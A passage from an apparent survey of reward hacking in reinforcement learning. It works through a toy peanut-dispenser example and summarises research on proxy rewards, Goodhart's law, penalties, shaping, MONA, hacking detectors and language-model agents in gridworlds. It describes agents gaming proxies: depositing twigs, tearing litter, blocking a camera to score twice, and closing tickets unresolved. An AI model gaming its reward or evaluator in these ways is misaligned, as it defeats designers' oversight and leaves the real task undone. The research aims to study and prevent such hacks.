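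In longer tasks, a policy that randomises at each step differs from one that picks a plan at random at the start. In a hallway, an agent that flips a coin at every step wanders about, while one that flips a coin only at the start walks to one end. Skalse and colleagues need a more technical argument for policies that randomise at each step. It relies on the return being a weighted sum of *visit counts*, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state.

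The peanut box meets the condition only if its sensor accepts exactly 10% of twigs, because twigs and waiting have the same true reward and so would also need the same proxy reward. Even a perfect sensor would not meet it. With such a sensor, an agent that deposits litter on 10% of trials and twigs on the rest has an average proxy reward of −0.04. The agent could raise this to 0 by always waiting, but then the box would get no litter.

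Ignoring bad policies does not help either. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return. With the 50% sensor, an agent might move from 98% litter and 2% waiting to 97% litter and 3% twigs. Its proxy reward rises from 0.490 to 0.497, but its true reward falls from 0.98 to 0.97.

More reward pairs are unhackable when the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. If at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes one reward until it reverses the order of two policies, which must tie before they swap places. For example, as the false acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, twigs tie with litter at 60% and then overtake it. If the only options are always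 litter, always twigs and always waiting, the reward pair is unhackable at every rate up to and including 60%.

Some learners have only a finite set of policies. The Q-learning agent with a fixed exploration rate has three, one for each action that can have the highest estimate. The policy-gradient agent can adjust its probabilities by any amount, so the stricter result applies to it.

### Is the definition too strict?

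Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call Skalse and colleagues' definition "clearly too restrictive" because it counts a proxy as unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. They omit the case of finite sets of policies, but the objection is fair for learners that can adjust their probabilities freely. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict".

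The formal definition of hackability treats all reversals alike, so moving from 98% to 97% litter counts as much as giving up litter altogether. With the 50% sensor, any policy within 0.01 of the best proxy reward still deposits litter on at least 90% of trials. A designer whose agent gets that close therefore has little to worry about, even though the proxy and true rewards are formally a hackable pair.

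Skalse and colleagues are more concerned that the definition is symmetric. It counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward against the proxy, even if training would never produce that behaviour. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviour of this kind still matters, because it might appear early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy before the true reward falls.

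They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely they are to come up in training. Weighting would require assumptions about the learning algorithm, which the original definition avoids. Under that definition, an unhackable pair is guaranteed to have no reversals, but knowing that a pair is hackable is very little help in judging how likely an agent is to go wrong.

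### Trust near a known policy

Laidlaw and colleagues note that designers usually pick a proxy reward that correlates with success under some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. In traffic, for instance, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys as long as people drive normally.

Their definition therefore uses a *base policy*, a known way of behaving from which optimization starts. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy with the highest possible proxy return has a lower true return than the base policy.

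Suppose the base policy for the peanut box deposits litter on 90% of trials, deposits twigs on 5% and waits on 5%. Its average proxy reward is 0.485 and its average true reward is 0.9. The correlation between the expected rewards of its actions is

r = 0.0135 / (0.119 × 0.3) ≈ 0.38

The correlation is the covariance of the two rewards under the base policy divided by the product of their standard deviations. The proxy therefore qualifies. But the policy that maximizes it yields only twigs and a true reward of 0, compared with 0.9 for the base policy, so the proxy is also hackable.

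The correlation is positive only because the base policy sometimes waits. Waiting scores badly on both rewards, which raises the correlation, while twigs lower it. With 93% litter, 5% twigs and 2% waiting, the correlation would be zero. Without any waiting, it would be −1. A designer could therefore get a reassuringly high correlation from the same faulty sensor by measuring it on an agent that waits more often.

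### Making departures expensive

Since the correlation describes only the base policy's behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing an agent for moving away from it. They measure the distance by the *chi-squared divergence*. In the peanut box, this means taking the change in each action's probability, squaring it, dividing by the base probability, and adding up the results:

χ² = (p − 0.9)² / 0.9 + (q − 0.05)² / 0.05 + (u − 0.05)² / 0.05

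Here p, q and u are the new probabilities of litter, twigs and waiting. The penalty is larger for changes to rare actions because the formula divides by each action's probability under the base policy. A policy that always chooses twigs has a divergence of 19, and taking an action that the base policy never takes would make the penalty infinite.

In a simplified version of their method, the agent maximizes 0.5p + 0.7q minus a weight times χ². The true reward is just the litter share.

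| Penalty weight | Litter | Twigs | Waiting | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.061 | 0.026 | 0.499 |
| 0.24 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.05 | 0.853 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 0.01 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 or less | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

At a weight of 0.5, the agent mostly replaces waiting with deposits, some of which are litter. By a weight of about 0.24, it has no waiting left to replace, and it can gain more proxy reward only by replacing litter with twigs. At 0.1, the true reward is back where it started, and at 0.05 the agent does worse than the base policy. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to decide where to stop lowering the weight.

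Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem uses the square root of the divergence. For any policy that takes only actions the base policy also takes, they prove that

(gain in true return) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy return) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. For the policy at weight 0.5, this guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.007, and the actual gain is 0.0135. For the policy at 0.05, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem promises no improvement. If the agent maximizes the proxy reward minus the square-root penalty, with the weight that the theorem recommends (about 0.11 here), it deposits litter on 92.6% of trials.

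To get this guarantee, the designer has to set that weight using r, which depends on the true reward. People could estimate r by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but the estimate might be poor if twigs are rare in the sample. The designer also needs a base policy worth staying close to. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments the right-hand side can't rise above zero even though some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards.

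### What the penalty did in larger simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five environments. Three simulated traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. In the fourth, they trained a language model against a small learned reward and used a larger learned reward as the true one. The fifth was a version of Leike and colleagues' tomato garden, with a sprinkler in place of the bucket. The figures below are median true returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

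| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent trained without a penalty ended up worse than its base policy, although the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under that policy in all five cases. Adding the penalty made every agent better than its base policy. The improvement was large in the traffic and glucose tasks but small in the pandemic task, where the agent missed most of the possible gain.

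The penalty's effect depended on what it measured. People who train language models on human feedback commonly penalize changes in action probabilities. In a one-step task like the peanut box, this is equivalent to penalizing changes in what the agent visits, but in longer tasks it isn't. A glucose controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's action probabilities, yet over time the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. In the glucose task, penalizing changes in action probabilities brought no improvement over the base policy, and in the tomato garden it raised the true return only to 6.24.

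These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights and reported the one with the best true return. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose a weight that way. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) raises this objection and proposes planning for the worst case instead.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

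In the robust version, the designer assumes a value of r and considers every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy under the base policy. The agent then maximizes its worst-case return over these functions. The objective resembles the earlier one, but subtracts the square of the standardized proxy gain from χ² before taking the square root. The agent is therefore penalized only for changes that go beyond the most direct way of raising the proxy reward.

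This works very well in the peanut box. From the base policy above, the most direct way of raising the proxy reward leads to 92.8% litter, 7.2% twigs and no waiting, and the agent stops there for any assumed correlation between 0 and about 0.93. With the correct correlation, 0.38, the guaranteed gain in true reward equals the actual gain.

The results were much less clear-cut in the tomato garden, where the base policy had a true return of 5.96 and the robust method reached 8.24 with an assumed correlation of 0.4. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues reached 9.10, but its agent spent about 25 times as much of its time on combinations of state and action that the base policy had not visited in the sample, where a correlation offers no protection.

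The assumed correlation had a dramatic effect:

| Assumed correlation | True return of the robust method |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 7.79 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 |
| 0.6 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |

When the assumed correlation was between 0.2 and 0.6, the agent improved on the base policy, but at 0.1 or 0.7 it did far worse than with no training. The older method was also sensitive. When the researchers derived its penalty weights from the same assumed correlations, its true return never exceeded 0.84, although those weights covered only a narrow range.

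The worst-case returns suggest that the training itself fell short. In the tomato garden, the robust agent's worst-case return was negative at every assumed correlation. The base policy always scores 0 on this scale, so an agent that copied it would have done better on the objective that the training was supposed to maximize.

### Goodhart's law in a triangle

In the penalty table, the true reward first rises and then falls as the agent pursues the proxy harder. This is what people usually mean by *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

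Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

- **Regressional:** picking the highest scores also picks luck. If a designer trains ten agents and keeps the one that received the most peanuts, part of its lead is probably chance.
- **Extremal:** the relationship between measure and goal held in ordinary conditions, but extreme scores occur elsewhere. All twigs is far from the base policy under which the correlation was positive.
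- **Causal:** someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as a teacher would by altering students' marks.
- **Adversarial:** others respond to the measure with aims of their own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation of why the true reward so often improves before it collapses, and it fits the peanut box well. Each policy can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are always choosing litter, always choosing twigs and always waiting. Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. For the original box, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is about 76 degrees.

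Suppose the agent starts by choosing each of its three actions equally often, then always adjusts those probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Point on the path | Litter | Twigs | Waiting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Edge | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.617 | 0.417 |
| Corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0 |

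Since the angle is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch also raises the true reward. When the agent reaches the edge where waiting has a probability of zero, it has to turn and follow the edge towards twigs. On this second stretch, every gain in proxy reward means less litter.

With the 50% sensor, the angle is only 49 degrees. The agent reaches the same edge at 56% litter but turns towards the litter corner, so the true reward keeps rising to the end. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always make the true reward fall, though larger angles make a fall more likely.

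In larger tasks, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape in which each point is a list of visit counts and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. An agent climbing towards the proxy's optimum may hit many boundaries and change direction each time. After any of these turns, the true reward can start to fall, and Karwowski and colleagues show that this risk grows as the agent keeps climbing.

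### Stopping at the edge

This picture suggests a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. At each stage, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance travelled through the shape, and stops once the result falls below

sin θ × (the steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the original peanut box, the steepest gain is 0.510 per unit of distance, so a bound of 76.1 degrees sets the threshold at 0.495. The first stretch has this steepest gain, but the second gains only 0.141, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the agent at the edge with 41.7% litter, where the true reward is highest on its path.

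If the designer had trusted the proxy more and set the bound at 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.132, and the agent would have gone all the way to twigs. The rule can also be too cautious. With the 50% sensor and its correct angle, it also stops the agent at the edge, with 56% litter, although the agent would have reached 100% by continuing. The rule stops there because it has to protect against every true reward within the permitted angle, and for some of these the second stretch would have been harmful.

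Karwowski and colleagues tested this in thousands of small generated worlds: grids of up to 14 × 14 cells, cliffs, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies increasingly far from the true one. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the return under the true reward.

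The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a designer's own proxy will fail. Stopping early prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was usually smaller when the angle was small.

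Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. They could calculate the angle in their experiments because they had created both rewards. A designer would have to estimate it, perhaps by paying experts to score some behaviour. If the bound is too low, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

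A more capable agent can move further along such a path before it gets stuck. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of how this affects the true reward. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four environments: traffic, the response to COVID, glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. In most experiments, they kept the proxy fixed and increased the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

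For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The clearest example is a motorway junction where the agent controls cars that are trying to merge. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars already on the motorway go faster, which raised the average speed even though the stopped cars made no progress.

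A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen the proxy and true rewards improve together, or at least no disaster, and would have had no reason to expect from that trend that a larger network would park a car on the slip road. The Q-learning agent in the peanut box also changes its behaviour suddenly, but with more trials rather than a larger network.

Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In Riverraid, under one of the proxies, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID simulation, more frequent testing for infection gave the agent better information and had a similar but smaller effect.

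With the other four proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned proxy reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. The researchers made all nine proxies flawed on purpose, and the agents were small by today's standards, so the five other cases show that a tolerable proxy can become a bad one as agents grow more capable, but not how often this happens.

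Failures also occurred with proxies that were not obviously poor. Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards across repeated runs of the same policy and found a positive correlation in most of the cases they examined, including some where the agent hacked the proxy. The correlation was usually weaker after training than near the start, but often still high.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing a new agent's action probabilities with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. They flagged the new agent if the two differed too much. Some of these detectors worked well on particular tasks, but each did little better than guessing on at least one. The best detector on one traffic task rated a bad policy as more suspect than a good one 89% of the time there, but only 45% or 60% of the time on the COVID task, depending on how the difference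 was measured.

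## Which repairs work in small setups?

Penalties for departing from a base policy and early-stopping rules limit how far an agent pursues a flawed reward. A designer can also repair the reward itself or the information it is based on. In small setups, these repairs close some loopholes, but some also create new ones.

### Fixing the sensor

If the designer cuts the peanut box's false acceptance rate from 80% to 50%, a twig is worth only 0.4, less than litter's 0.5, and the Q-learning agent quickly gives up twigs. Its twig estimate falls from 0.7 to below 0.5 after eleven twigs. This takes about 12 trials, compared with 360 to discover the loophole, because the agent is already depositing twigs on most trials.

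But the repaired sensor still counts objects. Suppose the agent tears a piece of litter into three, which raises the total effort from 0.4 to 0.6. The machine rewards each fragment 90% of the time, so the three fragments have an expected return of 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, compared with 0.5 for one whole piece. Kelly the dolphin supposedly used the same trick. If the box takes one object per trial, 100 trials with torn litter have an expected proxy return of 70 instead of 50, but they clear only about 33 original pieces of litter instead of 100.

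Even a perfect twig detector wouldn't help here, because every scrap is real litter. The designer has to change the reward, for example by making it proportional to weight, so that a third of a piece earns a third of a peanut. But this gives the agent a reason to add ballast. In the table, a twig weighs as much as a piece of litter, while a paper cup with a stone in it weighs three times as much and takes an effort of 0.7.

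| What the agent deposits | One peanut per object | Payment by weight | By weight, at most one peanut per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole piece of litter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same piece torn in three | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Twig | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cup with a stone in it | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Whole litter comes out best only in the last column. The designer could achieve this by patching the machine against each trick, but would first have to notice or anticipate the trick.

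### Bonuses that cancel out

An agent may still learn slowly from a repaired box, because it has to find litter and carry it there before it gets a peanut. The designer might add a bonus of 0.2 for picking up litter. Suppose a full trip takes ten steps, while picking up a piece and dropping it takes two steps and no effort. In 100 steps, ten trips earn 10 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 7, while picking up and dropping the same piece 50 times earns 50 × 0.2 = 10.

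Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. At each step, the agent receives the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0.2 while the agent holds litter and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1, then picking up litter adds 0.2 to the reward. Dropping or depositing it subtracts 0.2, because the agent no longer holds it. Picking up and dropping the same piece 50 times now earns nothing, and ten full trips earn 5.

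The proof is short. When the discounted bonuses of an episode with T steps are added up, every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent's actions can't change it. Every policy's return from a given starting point shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Without the zero at the end, the agent could keep 0.2 by grabbing a piece of litter on the last step. Ng and colleagues also prove that for any other form of bonus, there is some environment and original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is not optimal without it.

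The theorem guarantees that adding the potential doesn't change which policies are best under the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. Twigs would therefore remain the best choice in the original box. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, since a badly chosen potential can mislead the agent for a while.

Potentials also can't reward going in circles, even when the designer wants laps. A lap of the gridworld boat race ends where it began, so with γ = 1, any potential based on the boat's position adds nothing for a lap. The same is true of shuffling back and forth on one tile, so the two would still tie.

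### Means mistaken for ends

Picking up litter is a means to a clean park. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show that rewarding a means as if it were an end can be disastrous, even when the reward is small. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of moving it to an intermediate state, which earns −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

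With M = 100 and ε = 1/98, a full round takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state, and yields a total reward of 100 − 1 = 99. Suppose a proxy reward gives the agent 5 instead of −1 in the intermediate state and is otherwise correct.

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Completing rounds | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

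An agent that maximises this proxy never reaches the goal again, so it averages −1, the worst that any policy can get. With these numbers, a proxy reward of just over 1 for the intermediate state, about a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would be enough to keep the agent there.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward it leads to. The agent ends up with −1 however small the share of value in the mixture, provided M is large enough and ε is small enough. Such mixtures can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. For example, someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and a program could infer that they like the taste. A common learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards they have already collected. If people also consider future rewards and the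 method learns from comparisons of single moves, it learns the value function instead of the reward function. Using the value function as the proxy also leads to −1 in the three-state example.

Potential-based shaping can use the same information safely because it rewards changes in value. If the potential is the state's value, the agent gets a bonus for arriving in the intermediate state, but it gets no further bonus for staying there and still loses 1 per step.

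Rewards for intermediate steps are not always harmful. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that frequent rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones in 600 controlled runs. The three-state example is so sensitive because the agent can visit the goal only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect this combination in realistic tasks too, but leave a general theorem for later work.

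### Treating the stated reward as evidence

The agent could also take the reward less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume the designer chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. The agent therefore gives more weight to possible true rewards under which the stated reward would have worked well in those environments. In new conditions, it plans cautiously, for instance by choosing the action with the best worst case.

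The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a gridworld in which a robot has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer writes a reward for these terrains and forgets about lava, which does not appear on the training maps. On a new map with lava, an agent that takes the reward literally may walk straight across it. An agent that uses inverse reward design mostly goes around the lava, because the training maps contain no evidence about it and the agent considers that it might be terrible.

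The same reasoning applies to the peanut box. Suppose the designer wrote "a peanut for anything the sensor accepts" but could also have written "a peanut for litter only". The agent initially assigns equal probability to two possible aims. Twigs are worth 0.7 if the designer wants anything the sensor accepts and −0.1 if the designer wants only litter. Litter is worth 0.5 in both cases.

If the designer had only the yard without twigs in mind, both rewards would have led the agent to deposit litter. The designer's choice between them is therefore no evidence about twigs, and the odds stay even. In the park, the worst case is −0.1 for depositing twigs and 0.5 for depositing litter, so the cautious agent deposits litter.

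Now suppose the agent believes the designer had the park in mind, twigs included. Let the chance of writing each reward be proportional to e raised to five times the result it would bring by the designer's own standard. A designer who wanted only litter would then have written the loose reward about 5% of the time, and one who wanted anything the sensor accepts would have written it 73% of the time. The agent becomes 94% sure that twigs are welcome. An agent that acts on the average over these possibilities values twigs at 0.65 and deposits them. The written reward is misleading evidence because the designer had overlooked the twigs.

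Caution also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that would help it. An agent that avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar will avoid a new footbridge for the same reason.

### Asking people to compare

An agent that can't infer what the designer wants from the stated reward could ask for more information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains an agent on the current reward and shows a person pairs of episodes, one from this agent and one from a *reference policy*, such as a simple hand-written rule. The person picks the better episode in each pair. The method then updates the correction, trains a new agent and repeats the process.

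When the person's preference matches the original proxy, the method is designed to leave the rewards unchanged. When it doesn't, the method lowers the rewards in the episode the person rejected and is designed to avoid raising those in the episode they preferred. A minimal example, in which an agent chooses once between four options, shows why. The proxy gives option 1 the highest reward and option 4 the second highest, but option 4 is actually the best. The reference policy always picks option 3, which is better than option 1.

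The agent starts with option 1, and the person prefers option 3. The method lowers the reward for option 1 below the reward for option 3. Option 4 now has the highest reward, so the agent picks it and has found the best option after one comparison. If the method had raised the reward for option 3 instead, the agent might have copied the reference policy and never tried option 4. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in an example like this with n options, comparing random pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average.

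In a second example, some other option is better than option 4. The first comparison again moves the agent from option 1 to option 4, and the person prefers option 4 to option 3. This preference agrees with the proxy, so the method makes no further correction. The agent does better than the reference policy but never finds the best option.

The researchers also used a harder version of the tomato garden with the sprinkler, and a reference policy that waters only some of the plants. Each round used 361 comparisons. People preferred episodes with more tomato visits, so after 1,800 comparisons, a method that learned a reward from scratch had learned to reward the agent for being on a tomato cell, and the agent stayed on one. Marklund and colleagues describe this mistake.

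Another method corrected the proxy without comparing against a reference policy. Its first agent headed for the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips there. The method learned to reward the tomatoes on the way, but not those in the upper half of the garden.

Repairing the proxy with a reference policy matched or beat every alternative in the tomato garden and in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. It also beat the reference policy in all four. Each method had three training runs, and a program stood in for people by sampling preferences according to the true reward. Real people might find it much harder to compare whole episodes. In the diabetes task, training for longer on a repaired reward eventually made the true results worse, so the repair had not removed every loophole.

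### Approving one step at a time

A person who compares episodes can correct only the problems they recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent some hacks that a supervisor would not recognise. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner values an action for all the reward that follows. A MONA learner chooses the action a that maximises

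r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores all later rewards, as if γ were 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the supervisor expects each step to help.

Farquhar and colleagues test this in a gridworld based on Armstrong's block world, where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but an ordinary reinforcement learner comes to value it because it makes the second score possible. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning learned the hack and MONA did not. MONA's supervisor did not need to recognise the hack, because a supervisor who sees no use in putting a block in front of the camera gives that step no credit.

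In the peanut box, tearing litter takes effort and brings no peanut until the agent deposits the pieces. If the supervisor approves of picking up and carrying litter but sees no point in tearing it, a MONA agent has no reason to learn to tear. Depositing a twig brings a peanut at once, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot prevent hacks that need only one step. With a stricter sensor, twigs no longer bring peanuts but torn litter still does, so the two repairs would work well together.

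The supervisor has to base approval on a prediction of how useful an action will be, not on its observed outcome. If the supervisor sees that torn litter brings more peanuts and starts approving of tearing, the agent can learn the hack again. Farquhar and colleagues confirm in experiments that this can happen when approval depends on outcomes. The agent also still has a reason to make a single step look more useful than it is.

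MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn an excellent plan whose steps look useless to the supervisor. For example, a supervisor might not have approved AlphaGo's unconventional 37th move. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Learning from one-bit warnings

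A supervisor who can't say how useful each step is may still be able to say when something has gone wrong. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests how much an agent can learn from such warnings. The agent is a language model that plans its moves in a small world. After each episode, it sees its visible reward and which steps were dangerous, but not why. After three episodes, it writes a short list of rules to follow in the next three. The model's parameters never change, so everything it learns is in those rules.

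In Leike and colleagues' side-effects world, a box blocks the short way to the goal, and pushing it into a corner subtracts 10 points from the hidden score. Two different models each had a median hidden score of 43 with warnings and 35 without them. One of the rules was a correct explanation of the danger: "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe."

Gallego also built text versions of the worlds. In one, the agent handles ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket earns 1 point on both the visible and the hidden score, while closing it unresolved earns 3 visible points and loses 1 hidden point. With fixed instructions and no warnings, both models closed all ten unresolved, for 30 visible and −10 hidden points. With warnings, both learned to resolve them all, for 10 points on each score.

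The results were less consistent in the absent supervisor world. One model reached the best hidden score of 41 in all three runs, but the other had a median of 25. False alarms also did the most damage there. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, hidden scores fell by 15% on average across five gridworlds, but they fell from 41 to 17 in the absent supervisor world. Gallego suspects that missed dangers would be worse than false alarms but did not test this.

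Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. But the agents in that comparison were told "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when they had done something dangerous. That message was false reassurance, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm of reflecting on reward alone.

The program that issues the warnings needs access to the hidden score. In the peanut box, a buzzer that detected every twig would make the repair trivial, because the designer could connect it to the dispenser so that twigs no longer earned peanuts. Gallego replies that recognising a dangerous action is easier than writing a rule that explains it. This is a good answer when a person can watch the agent during training but not afterwards, because the written rules remain in use and someone can read and correct them.

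### How a designer would notice a hack

The simplest check is to empty the peanut box and look at the contents. A random sample of ten objects usually contains no twigs before the Q-learning agent switches to twigs and nine or ten afterwards. The check works well because the designer can recognise a twig at a glance and the switch is so complete.

In larger tasks, someone has to decide which episodes are worth inspecting. Shihab and colleagues built six automatic detectors for this. One flags an episode when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward moves away from its usual level. Another learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags unusual ones. They compared the detectors' results with experts' labels on 2,156 episodes, 21.3% of which contained hacking. The detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained it.

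In 1,000 episodes, about 213 of them containing hacking, the detectors would catch about 174 hacks, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. If only 1% of episodes contained hacking and the error rates stayed the same, they would catch about 8 hacks and raise 60 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Some detectors also need a measure of the true reward, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem where people disagree about the goal.

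A later version of the same work, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, proposes a more direct test. The designer changes something that should not affect real success and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the agent may have been exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. The later version reports the same detection figures for reinforcement learning as the earlier one, which obtained them with its six detectors and without any such changes, so the figures are not evidence that stress tests work.

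In the peanut box, a stress test could reveal the hack through a drop in reward. The designer records what the agent does in the park and scores the same deposits with a second sensor that accepts only 10% of twigs. An agent that deposits litter earns 0.5 per trial with either sensor, while one that deposits twigs earns 0.7 with the original sensor and 0 with the second.

The test would miss torn litter, because both sensors reward every piece. Weighing the contents of the box would reveal the tearing. After 100 deposits of torn litter, the machine would have delivered about 90 peanuts, but the litter in the box would weigh only as much as 33 whole pieces.

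## Do language models make the same mistakes in the same small worlds?

A language model brings far more knowledge to a gridworld than an agent that starts with a table of zeros. It can already read a simple map, and its training text may describe the worlds that Leike and colleagues published. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao turned those worlds into text and tested language models in them. The models often had poor hidden scores, as the older agents did, but in several worlds the cause seems to have been different.

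### Four models and no stated goal

In these tests, the model receives the grid as rows of characters, with the letter A marking its own position. At each step, it writes its reasoning and then chooses up, down, left or right. The prompt includes its last four observations and moves but mentions no goal, reward or danger. Çağatan and Zhao left these out so that the model could not recall the safe behaviour from its training text.

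They tested four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of the open model Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons at length before it answers. Each model played 100 episodes per world, each limited to 50 steps instead of the original 100. In this table, the first number is the visible reward and the second is the hidden score.

| World | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
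|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |
| Absent supervisor | 14.81 / 0.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 22.49 / 5.39 | 25.80 / 12.30 |
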